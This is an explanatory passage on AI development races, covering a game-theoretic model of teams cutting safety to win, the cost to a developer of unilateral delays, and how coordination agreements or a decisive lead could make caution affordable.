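A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. When e = 1, the team considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster.

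Suppose all teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Doing so is worthwhile if winning that way is worth more than s·(1 − e), which is what it expects from letting the leader win. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which the second team has no reason to undercut it:

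s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Leader's advantage Δ | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A narrow lead is dangerous even if the rivals don't dislike each other much. More teams can raise the risk, since the top two are then likely to be closer together. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information can raise it too, because a team that knows exactly how close its rivals are can tell how much safety it must give up to win.

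The model is harsh because only the first AI matters and each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Real developers sell competing AIs side by side, and some safety work makes those AIs more useful. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the model explains why a developer might cut safety even though it fears a disaster.

A developer that slows down alone may give everyone else little extra time. Suppose the leading company delays training its next model by six weeks to improve security and alignment, but continues its smaller-scale research. If a rival two weeks behind keeps going, the first model with those capabilities arrives only two weeks later than it would have. The company could still use the six weeks to make its own model safer.

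The company would also lose ground to its rivals. If it lost a full six weeks of progress while ability was doubling every year, it would be about 8% less able than otherwise. If ability were doubling every month, it would be less than half as able. The real loss should be smaller because other research continues. A single delay also doesn't put the company further and further behind, as a permanently lower growth rate would.

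A delay that recurs with every model could hold the company back more over time. Suppose the company also waits 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable. If it produced a new model every three months, it would do this research without its latest model about 15% of the time. If it produced one every four weeks, that would rise to half the time. As a company grows, it can more easily afford a safety measure that costs a fixed amount of money, but a fixed delay loses it more progress as research speeds up.

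### When caution stops being a disadvantage

If all developers delayed by the same amount, none would lose its place. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, an enforced minimum safety level of 0.9 would limit the chance of disaster to 10%, because the second team could no longer win by choosing a lower level. But the teams would have to be able to check each other's safety work. Without an agreement, knowing more about each other's abilities would make the race worse.

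An agreement to limit growth can last for a while even if a few outsiders don't join. Suppose a coalition holds 90% of all resources and limits its growth to 20% a year, while outsiders with the other 10% grow by 30%. The outsiders would need about 27 years to overtake the coalition, which leaves time to persuade them or to combine against them, as with coalitions against a leader. If the outsiders doubled every month and the coalition every two months, the outsiders would overtake it in a little over six months. In Hanson's race for empty star systems, even one small group of outsiders could take the whole frontier if its ships were faster.

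A cautious system with a large enough lead would not need an agreement. In the race model, a leader can choose complete safety once its lead is at least as large as the enmity between rivals, so friendlier relations reduce the lead it needs. A cautious singleton could also enforce property rights in space, which would remove the reason to rush to claim resources there. Dai regarded a decisive lead and coordination between governments as the main alternatives if copying rivals' strategies proved too difficult. But a developer without such a lead would have to race to get it, taking the risks that its caution was meant to avoid.
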